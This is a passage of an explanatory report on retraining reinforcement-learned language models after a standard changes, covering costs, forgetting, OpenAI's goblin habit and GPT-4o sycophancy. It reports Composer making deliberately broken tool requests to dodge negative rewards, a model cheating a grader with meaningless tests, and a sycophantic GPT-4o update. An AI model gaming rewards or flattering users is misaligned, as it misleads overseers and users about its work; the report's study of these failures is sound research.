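Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which training has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000.

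The formula can describe the trade-off OpenAI faced. In this invented example, B is 1 for both options. Continued training starts at 50%, has a ceiling of 80% and is halfway from start to ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. The rerun starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 90% and reaches its halfway point after 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Continued training | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 67% |
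| 50,000 | 79% | 84% |

A developer who compared continuing with rerunning after 10,000 hours would choose to continue, although the rerun overtakes at about 27,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that some training methods looked better at first but ended up worse. The ceiling can also depend on details unrelated to behavior the model learned earlier. In one of their comparisons, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

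They tested the formula mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and kept the model and training data fixed within each fit. It is unknown whether the formula holds for a policy that has to unlearn something. For a revised guideline, the developer would also need to fit a separate curve to the affected questions, because there may be so few of them that an average over all medical questions would hide a failure to learn the new recommendation.

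### The rest of the bill

The published costs mostly describe successful runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares what three companies spent on training released models, including pretraining, with their total spending on computing for research and development.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
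|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most final runs, and their margins of error are wide. For MiniMax, one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost.

Multiplying the price of a rerun by five or ten to match these shares would probably overstate the cost. Much of the other spending goes toward finding a method that works, and a developer who already has one can reuse it after a revision. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five for the same reason. But if the revision requires a new kind of reward model or grader, the developer will have to do some of the experimenting again.

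Expert labour is a separate cost. DeepSeek's breakdown covers only computing, although human annotators checked some of the reasoning in R1's training data. Lambert's example of a smaller labelling contract is about $500,000, which is more than the cost of all the computing in that breakdown. A developer using written rubrics would also need experts. Checking HealthBench's criteria, estimated earlier at 800 hours, would cost $120,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

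A developer has to pay for new labels or rubrics whether it continues training the old policy or starts again, so continuing cuts the total cost by a smaller percentage than it cuts the computing cost. Suppose new labels cost $500,000 and a rerun costs $294,000, as in DeepSeek's breakdown. If continuing needs a fifth of the computing, as in the rough estimate for OpenAI Five, the total falls from $794,000 to about $559,000, a saving of 30%. For a small model with a $600 rerun and the same labeling cost, the saving would be about 0.1%. A developer of a small model therefore has little financial reason to risk a weaker result by continuing.

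Both options also require evaluation. Jackson and colleagues test each new version of Composer before releasing it, because an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways. Those tests fit into a five-hour cycle because software can run them. Meta's trials of its chat models took seven days, and a medical model would probably need doctors to read some of its answers. Frequent small updates require more of these checks, even if each update needs little training.

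Grouping revisions together reduces both costs. ChronoEvo covers 275 series of guidelines. If each changed only once every seven years, like the British asthma advice, there would still be about 39 revisions a year. At $294,000 each, separate reruns would cost about $11.5 million a year in computing, while one every three months would cost about $1.2 million. Some of the model's advice would then be up to three months out of date, unless the developer supplied the new guidelines in the prompt until the next rerun.

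### A guideline doesn't keep score

After Valve changed the rules, the game still determined exactly who had won, so the most important part of OpenAI Five's reward was correct immediately. The policy could also play as many games as it needed under the new rules. No medical model has this advantage, because a revised guideline doesn't provide new labels or examples, and the developer may misinterpret it.

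The changes to the game were also milder than a reversal. Berner and colleagues expected most of what the policy had learned to remain useful after each change, and the goal was always to win. The 98% result compares overall skill, so it doesn't show how well either system dropped a particular habit. Observers noticed that OpenAI Five kept many early characteristics of its play as it improved, including a reliance on large group fights, though it may have kept them because they were good tactics.

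Some habits did become outdated. A creature called Roshan easily killed the untrained heroes, so the policy learned to stay away. Later the heroes were strong enough to win, but the policy no longer tried. The team solved this by varying Roshan's health in training, so that it was sometimes very easy to kill. They also found that the policy could quickly learn never to use a new action, and so never discover when it was useful. This is the sampling problem from the asthma example, and it occurred even with an exact reward.

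Composer is a closer comparison for an imperfect reward, because Cursor has to infer the reward from how users respond. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor began counting broken requests as failures, and changed the reward for edits after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer of them. According to Jackson and colleagues, the second correction stabilised the behaviour while training continued. This is an encouraging sign for continued training, which researchers began to test more systematically in 2026.

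But Cursor could see the problem quickly, since users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour. A patient who gets outdated advice about an inhaler may not have a severe attack for months, and the developer may never hear about it.

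## Continuing reinforcement learning instead of starting again

OpenAI Five kept up with a changing game for ten months but levelled off below the skill that a fresh run reached. It had learned the game from scratch, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with much more general knowledge and so may cope better with repeated updates. Most experiments on repeated updates teach a model new skills and check whether it keeps the old ones. One experiment from July 2026 changes facts that the model may already have learned, which is closer to a revised standard, but its results are less certain.

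### Why on-policy training forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much models forget when they learn a new task by supervised fine-tuning or by GRPO. The researchers taught the small language model Qwen 2.5 3B mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. GRPO used a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare ones that had become equally good at the new task. On unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense and programming, the GRPO models scored almost as well as before. The models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost more of their old abilities as they improved at the new task, especially when that task was mathematics.

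To find out why, the team used a network small enough to train many times over. It had learned to recognise clothing and to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, and the team then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so there were many ways to be right. How much the network forgot about clothing closely followed this quantity:

E_new prompts[KL(π_0 ‖ π)]

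where π_0 is the original model and π the trained one. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from this small network. In the language models the fit was looser, at 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. A developer can calculate the KL divergence from the new prompts alone, without keeping any old data.

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less because they ended up closer to the original model. Fine-tuning the network on the correct labels closest to its original guesses made it forget even less than reinforcement learning did. In a comparison of four training methods on the chemistry questions, the two that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the original, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

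Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with a reward of 1 or 0, that this kind of training reaches the closest policy that is always correct. For a single prompt, that policy is the original one with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up:

π(y) = π_0(y) / P_0 for correct answers, and 0 for all others

where P_0 is the probability that the original policy answers correctly. Its KL divergence from the original is −log P_0.

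In the asthma example, the trained policy recommends the combination inhaler 1.8% of the time, so the closest correct policy is about 4.0 away. If it had recommended that inhaler half the time, the distance would be 0.7. When the reward is accurate and there is no KL penalty, staying close to the old policy doesn't preserve the outdated recommendation, because every correct policy excludes it. But the more strongly the old policy favors that recommendation, the further it has to move and, if the pattern holds for revisions, the more forgetting there will be elsewhere.

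Among correct answers, features that don't affect the reward also stay as common as they were. Suppose two-thirds of the old policy's few combination-inhaler answers also tell the patient to rely on a blue inhaler for sudden symptoms. If the reward depends only on the main prescription, the closest correct policy still gives that extra advice two-thirds of the time.

### The same pattern over seven tasks

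Lai, Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2026, first posted in July 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, on seven sets of questions about images, one set after another.

| Measure | Before training | Fine-tuning in sequence | GRPO in sequence | Fine-tuning on all seven together |
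|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the seven tasks | 49.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.9% |
| Average drop from each task's best score (points) | – | 10.4 | 2.3 | – |
| Science questions | 90.5% | 76.1% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Pathology images | 21.8% | 62.2% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
| MMMU (university-level questions, not trained on) | 52.1% | 40.1% | 54.2% | 47.8% |

The model kept far more of what it had learned with GRPO than with fine-tuning, but it learned much less about pathology images, the one medical subject in the sequence. GRPO did better in a text-only test, where a model trained on American medical licensing questions and then on school mathematics scored 60.7% on the medical questions, compared with 49.6% with fine-tuning.

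Removing the KL penalty hardly changed the average accuracy (59.5% against 60.0%), but training became unstable and the team had to restart it several times. Lai and colleagues think GRPO forgets less because it makes no update when every answer in a group gets the same score, whereas fine-tuning always pushes the model towards the supplied answer. In the asthma example, about 86 of every hundred groups produce no update for this reason. Skipping questions the model always gets right protects old knowledge, but skipping those it always gets wrong slows down a revision.

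Their faster version of GRPO would make that worse. It first tries each prompt a few times and discards the ones the model never gets right, which removed about half the data. After a guideline revision, it would discard many of the prompts on which the policy still gives only the old recommendation.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found the same resistance to forgetting in robotics. They trained a large pretrained robot model on several series of manipulation tasks, using GRPO and small added matrices like those in *FLoRA*. In each of the three main series, the model's average success rate came within five points of joint training, with almost no forgetting. Removing any one of the large pretrained model, the small matrices or the on-policy learning increased forgetting.

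### Matching a model trained on everything at once

Low forgetting doesn't guarantee a good final model. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Continual Reasoning Gym to compare continued training with joint training on all the tasks. Its 30 tasks are split into five sequences: one of ten text puzzles, such as decoding a cipher or measuring water with jugs, one of six kinds of algebra problem, and three of visual puzzles. A program checks every answer. The team trained Qwen3-4B on the text tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the visual ones.

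Continued training and joint training each had 500 steps per sequence of tasks. Continued training divided the steps equally among the tasks and trained on them in order, while joint training mixed all the tasks from the first step. Continued training lost only 2.47 points on earlier tasks, averaged over the five sequences, but its final accuracy was 88% of joint training's.

To find the rest of the gap, Luo and colleagues split the final average into parts:

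final = start + F × (T − 1)/T + L + B × (T − 1)/T

Here T is the number of tasks and L is the average gain while the model trains on a task directly. F is the average gain on a task before its turn, from practice on earlier tasks, and B is the average change after its turn. A negative B means forgetting. On the ten text puzzles, the results were:

| Training | Start | F | L | B | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
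| Continued | 17.5% | +17.2 | +15.4 | +1.6 | 49.9% |
| Continued, with CPR | 17.5% | +20.7 | +26.0 | +1.2 | 63.3% |
| Joint | 17.5% | – | – | – | 65.3% |

Plain continued training caused no forgetting on average here, since training on later puzzles slightly improved performance on earlier ones. It still finished 15 points behind because the model had learned too little from each task while training on it. The puzzles also had a lot in common. The gradients of different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.345, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found almost no similarity between the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness.

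CPR, or Continual Prompt Replay, uses that overlap by filling up to half of each batch with prompts from earlier tasks. It discards the old answers and has the current policy write five new ones for each prompt, which the checking program for that task scores. It chooses prompts with a recent pass rate between 0.24 and 0.70, meaning two or three of the five answers were correct. A run took 14.8 hours on eight chips, compared with 14.6 hours without CPR. Reusing answers from an earlier policy gave a final accuracy of 47.5%, which was worse than using no replay.

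CPR reached an average of 103% of joint training's accuracy across the five sequences. Without one visual sequence, in which CPR scored 37.2% and joint training 30.9% on four-way multiple-choice questions, the average would be about 99%. That is still much better than plain continued training, and CPR could require far fewer training steps than joint training. A developer who repeated joint training as each of ten tasks arrived, with 50 steps per task, would need 2,750 steps in all instead of 500.

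CPR also has an advantage when standards are revised, although Luo and colleagues did not test this case. It replays prompts, so the policy writes new answers and these receive new scores, whereas replayed preference pairs keep their old labels. Once the developer has corrected the reward, old asthma questions will train the policy on the new guideline.

The rule for choosing prompts would probably exclude the questions affected by the revision, though. If the old policy passed an asthma question five times out of five under the 2017 guideline, CPR would exclude it from replay as too easy. If the developer rescored it under the new guideline, the policy would probably fail all five times (a 91% chance at the usual 1.8% pass rate), and CPR would exclude it as too hard. The developer would have to add the affected questions separately, along with some correct answers.

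### When the facts themselves change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests whether a model can replace particular facts and leave the rest alone. The researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia, dated 20 November 2025, 1 December 2025, 1 January 2026 and 1 February 2026, and took 500 changed facts for training from each consecutive pair. They updated Qwen3-8B on each set in turn. After each update, they tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same in all four copies.

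They were looking for what they call "catastrophic memorizing", a model's failure to update outdated beliefs while keeping its other knowledge intact. The term is a counterpart to catastrophic forgetting. Outdated behaviour is a similar failure, but it concerns what a model does, such as which inhaler it recommends, whereas the Wikipedia test covers only short factual answers.

The eight update methods differ in what they change. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's system prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits notes that go into the prompt. SDFT fine-tunes the model while pulling it towards its previous version, and SDPO trains it to prefer its better answers to its worse ones. Cartridges stores information from the articles in a small add-on, and In-place TTT temporarily changes the model's weights for each input. The other two are GRPO and ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

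| Methods | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA and ACE (prompt optimisation) | Largest gains | Worsened, from 0.32 to 0.26 with GEPA |
| SDFT and SDPO (self-distillation) | Little learned | Worsened, from about 0.30 to 0.15 with SDFT |
| GRPO | Up 6.2 points at best, 1.6 on average | Largely preserved |
| Cartridges and In-place TTT (compression) | Little change | Largely preserved |

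GRPO looks like the best compromise, but the evidence is weak. With 50 test questions, each fact counts for two points, so GRPO's best result amounts to about three facts and its average gain to less than one. The paper lists the test facts separately from the 500 used in training. If the two sets don't overlap, some of the gain may come from learning the expected kind of answer.

The data were also noisy. In one example, the expected answer for São Paulo's twin city is "Buenos Aires", but a city can have several twins, so an edit to the list does not necessarily make an earlier answer wrong. The researchers therefore built a cleaner version with only kinds of fact that have a single checkable answer. They also used a language model to remove cosmetic edits and gave partial credit for partly correct answers.

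On the cleaner data, self-distillation no longer damaged the unchanged facts. The main text attributes the original damage to SDFT's pull towards the old model, but the noisy data probably also caused much of it. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the changed facts at the last step, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning learned almost none of the changed facts and did not damage the unchanged ones.

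All the weight-training methods used very few training steps, about 16 per update. GRPO also has the sampling problem here, since training can reinforce a new fact only after the model happens to generate it.

### What staying close protects

Staying close to the old model protects knowledge that is still valid, but may also preserve outdated behaviour. The evidence that it protects knowledge is strong. Studies by Shenfeld, Lai, Hu and Luo and their colleagues all found little forgetting with on-policy training, in models for text, images or robot control.

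There is less evidence for the second half, and most of it is indirect. Luo and colleagues added a KL penalty that held the policy close to its previous version on old prompts. Compared with plain continued training, the penalty improved results after each task's turn, which added 5.4 points to the final average, but it weakened learning during the turn, which took away 5.0 points. Some of the 5.4 points came from late learning rather than better memory. In algebra, direct training raised accuracy by only 4.3 points per task with the penalty, compared with 29.1 without it, and the model then partly caught up while training on other tasks.

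SDFT's results show the tension more directly. In another experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the model learned tool use, finance and biology in turn, and SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three. On the cleaner Wikipedia data, SDFT kept the unchanged facts but failed to learn the changed ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, which has no pull towards the old model, failed in the same way, so the short training may explain the failure as much as the pull does.

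None of these experiments first rewards a model for an answer and then penalises it for the same answer. In the Wikipedia test, the old facts came from pretraining, and in the others, the new tasks didn't contradict the old ones. In their impact statement, Lai and colleagues warn that preserving a model's behaviour can also preserve biases and unsafe capabilities, and they suggest targeted unlearning where necessary.

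A developer can still treat the KL penalty and on-policy sampling separately, though both keep the model close to its old policy. In the asthma example, the penalty caused the 50% limit, while on-policy sampling only delayed the new answer. When a standard is revised, it therefore seems sensible to omit the penalty on the affected questions, keep it on the others, and supply some correct answers at the start.

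### When the reward is noisy

In the Wikipedia experiment, GRPO rewarded the model for matching a known answer, and Continual Reasoning Gym checks answers with a program. Medical advice can rarely be scored in either way. In a third experiment, by the same researchers as the Wikipedia one, Qwen3-8B read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports per year, in order from 2015 to 2020. A report is little help in predicting the next month's price, so whether a prediction was right was often partly luck.

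GRPO's accuracy fell on both earlier and later years. SDFT, which had learned little from the changed facts, stayed at about 50% on earlier years and rose to about 62% on later ones. The researchers suggest that GRPO does poorly because it depends on ranking the answers within each group, so a noisy reward can reinforce a wrong answer.

Suppose the grader in the asthma update gives each answer 1 or 0, and gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random. About 86 in every hundred groups contain only old answers, and with a perfect grader these produce no update. With this grader, 57% of them contain both passes and fails, so the policy learns to prefer some blue-inhaler answers to others for no reason. That makes about 49 misleading groups in every hundred, while only 13 or 14 contain the new answer. The random preferences cancel out over enough groups, but they slow the training.

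### Frequent updates in production

Cursor has continued training from user feedback since at least 2025, starting with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short cycle provides plenty of on-policy data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

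Their simplified reward shows how a developer could change a standard in such a system. To make Tab offer a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%, they give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. For any threshold τ, the same pattern gives 1 − τ and −τ. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

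(1 − τ)p − τ(1 − p) = p − τ

If Cursor raised the threshold from 25% to 40%, the expected reward for a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance would fall from 0.05 to −0.10. Tab would still be making many such suggestions, so it would quickly learn from the negative rewards to stop. Lowering the threshold again would be harder, because Tab would by then rarely make those suggestions and would get little evidence that they had become worthwhile.

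This suggests that on-policy training can discourage a common outdated answer faster than it can teach a rare replacement. However, discouraging the outdated answer requires a reward with a fixed zero point, which GRPO's group averages don't provide.

Each five-hour training cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, uses billions of tokens from user interactions. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. In trials of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A company with that much feedback can average out a lot of noise, but the developer of a medical model would have far fewer questions about any one recommendation.

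*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor gave Composer 2.5 written comments as well as rewards during reinforcement learning. A comment can include the right answer even when the policy never produces it, so written feedback might help a policy learn newly recommended treatments.

*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can still improve after extensive reinforcement learning. The programming company Cognition started from Kimi K2.7, which had already been through such training. Cognition's model scored 42.3% on FrontierCode, the company's own programming test, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal, it scored 81.5%, compared with 72.7%. OpenAI Five's plateau may therefore not be typical of language models. But Cognition was adding to Kimi's programming skill, and the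 scores don't measure whether any habits from Kimi's earlier rewards survived.

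## OpenAI's goblins: a habit that outlasted the reward that taught it

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why several versions of ChatGPT kept comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. It traces this mostly harmless habit from a faulty reward into later models and lists the corrections OpenAI tried.

### A reward for sounding nerdy

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include creature words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but OpenAI investigated again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.

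The second investigation found that most of the mentions came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. Its system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

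OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, but a small difference could have been enough to teach the habit. In the formula for the optimal policy, a lead of 0.3 points at β = 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 20.

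### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. Staff found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion over training with and without the prompt.

A simple statistical model would produce this pattern. Suppose the log odds that a response mentions a goblin are a + c, where a depends on the system prompt and c is the same under every prompt. If the Nerdy reward raises c by 0.7, the odds roughly double under every prompt. A rate of 8% under the Nerdy prompt would become about 15%, and a rate of 0.1% elsewhere would become about 0.2%. Goblins would still be far more common under the Nerdy prompt, but they would also be about twice as common elsewhere. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's evidence for the transfer is strong but not conclusive, because it doesn't report a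 comparison run without the reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments prompted partly by OpenAI's account. They fine-tuned small open models on answers containing the word "Goblin", always under one system prompt, and then tested them under others. They did the same for three other habits, using 15 training prompts and two base models, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. Their measure of how narrowly a habit stayed in place was

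narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Habits spread more widely when the training prompt left the model's internal activity close to what it is with no system prompt. Distance from that baseline correlated with the narrowness of the habit at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

By this finding, goblins trained under a distinctive personality should have appeared mostly under that personality. One of the prompts was a "Playful Mentor", which sounds a lot like Nerdy, and goblins trained under it were 61.9 percentage points more common there than elsewhere. But earlier training could weaken this separation. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model goblins with no system prompt and then taught it sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) under other prompts, the gap in sycophancy between those prompts and the rest fell from 20.7 points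 to 7.4. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, which may help explain why goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

The team also found a way to contain the habit. While training under one prompt, they added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. These are the results for goblins taught under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant":

| Model | Fine-tuning | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
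|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With the penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

A developer could use this to keep British asthma advice from spreading to users elsewhere, if a system prompt identifies the country. But like other KL penalties, it would also preserve any outdated advice the model already gave without a system prompt.

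The experiments suggest that if a developer teaches the new asthma advice only under a specialised "family doctor" prompt, the model may keep recommending the blue inhaler in ordinary chat. Training the correction without a system prompt, or with a very generic one, should make it spread further.

### Old answers as new training data

OpenAI also describes a second way the habit can spread, from one model to the next. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning uses ideal answers written by people or by existing models. If some highly rewarded answers contain goblins, the next model learns to imitate them before its own reinforcement learning begins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

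The effect of a small preference can grow quickly this way. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a creature, and a developer selecting answers to train the next model is twice as likely to keep those as any others. About 2% of the new training data then mentions a creature. If each new model mentions creatures as often as its training data does, and the developer repeats the selection, the share reaches 24% after five rounds. Making the selection neutral then would stop the growth but leave the share at 24%, so the developer would also have to filter the data to lower it.

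OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

Under a neutral reward, as in the asthma arithmetic, a habit should survive once the reward that taught it is gone. The goblins don't prove this, because OpenAI did not test it. Reused data and the early start may be enough to explain GPT-5.5's goblins, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 trained on the faulty reward for a time. A proper test would be to continue training GPT-5.4 without the reward or any data full of creatures, then measure how often it mentions goblins.

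### What each correction could reach

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, filtered its training data, and added an instruction to Codex when employees noticed the habit in early versions of GPT-5.5. These corrections acted at different points:

| Correction | What it could change | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the personality | Answers to people who had been using it | The model's weights, and goblins under other prompts |
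| Removing the reward | Later reinforcement learning | Finished models and saved answers |
| Filtering the data | Models trained on the filtered data | Existing models, and tics nobody had searched for |
| Adding the instruction | GPT-5.5's answers in Codex, immediately | GPT-5.5's weights, and its answers without the instruction |

Retiring the personality quickly reduced goblin mentions because so many of them came from it. If its former users then saw goblin mentions at the ordinary rate, the total would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI attributes the drop it saw in GPT-5.4 Thinking to the retirement.

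The instruction was blunter, banning mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). It appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026). OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without those lines, for users who wanted it to mention the creatures again.

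How far an instruction can override training varies widely. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which had accepted none of the harmful requests in their test, until it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse then cut the acceptance rate to 26.2%.

In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a grader that a model could fool by writing its own meaningless test. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Their penalty, applied during training, reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, close to the 45.4% from ordinary training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy was only 40.7%, compared with 38.0% before training. The accuracy figures varied enough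 between runs that the ranking is uncertain.

When a clinical standard is revised, an instruction is still a sensible first step, but it has to be present wherever people use the model. A hospital that uses its own system prompt might never receive the developer's correction.

### Did later models keep the habit?

OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 within months. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced on 6 August that new GPT-5.6 models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, later reported that OpenAI would withdraw GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October and direct users to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

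Nobody seems to have published a count of creature words for these successors. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of verbal habits up to 1 October, found few comparable measurements of the newest models from any company. Users had noticed the goblins without being asked to look, so a lack of prominent complaints would be mildly encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI's filters had removed the habit or only made it rare.

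Outside tests can also miss a real habit. While people were still guessing at the cause, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported on about an hour of attempts to get five GPT models to mention goblins. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of ten answers, with or without the Codex prompt. The post presented this as evidence against the idea that human-feedback training had caused the habit. But OpenAI had found goblins as stray metaphors in answers about other things, and a question about fantasy doesn't test for those. The post also notes that Arena, a site where people compare models, had seen the pattern in its own traffic. A developer checking for an outdated recommendation should sample real conversations as well as ask about the guideline directly.

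### Restoring an earlier model

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with an unwanted habit much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and staff changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

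The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Most automated tests had looked good, as had a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway.

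Rolling back worked because the earlier model was closer to what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so the update had moved the model away from an unchanged standard. The rollback also removed whatever the update had improved.

Reverting to an earlier model would have been a poor remedy for the goblin habit. Both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had it, and OpenAI thinks it may have started even earlier. Returning to a model without it would have meant giving up several generations of other improvements.

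After a clinical guideline is revised, there may be no suitable model to restore. Every version trained before November 2024 learned the old British asthma advice or something older. An earlier model can still serve as the starting point for rerunning the training, or as a fallback if an update makes the advice for eight-year-olds worse. A developer who falls back on it would also have to put the new guideline in the prompt, because the restored weights can't contain it.

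### Outdated advice is harder to spot

The reward for goblins was faulty from the start and never matched OpenAI's standard, and the habit it taught was a matter of style. The episode therefore doesn't show how a model behaves when its developer reverses an answer that used to be right. Correcting such an answer might be harder or easier than removing the goblins.

The goblin habit was also very easy to notice, because the word is rare and looks odd in an answer about software. Even so, OpenAI took months after the first count of the word to find the cause. A recommendation for a blue inhaler, by contrast, looks ordinary, and a doctor who still prescribes them might read it without noticing anything wrong.

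Counting words would not help much either. Wu and colleagues distinguish how often a pattern appears from how often it appears without good reason:

unwarranted rate = answers with at least one unwarranted use / all answers

The share of answers that mention "goblin" is probably close to the share that mention it without good reason. But suppose a developer checks 1,000 answers about asthma and finds a SABA in 300. If 240 of those correctly recommend it alongside regular ICS for a young child, and the other 60 wrongly recommend it alone, the SABA appears in 30% of answers but is unwarranted in only 6%. A text search can measure the 30%, but measuring the 6% takes someone who knows the new guideline, or a grader that reliably applies it.

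OpenAI's audit of the reward should carry over better. For each question affected by the revision, a developer can collect answers with the old treatment and answers with the new one, then compare their scores under each reward used in training. Unlike OpenAI, the developer would know what to look for as soon as the guideline came out, and could search the saved answers before the next model started training on them.
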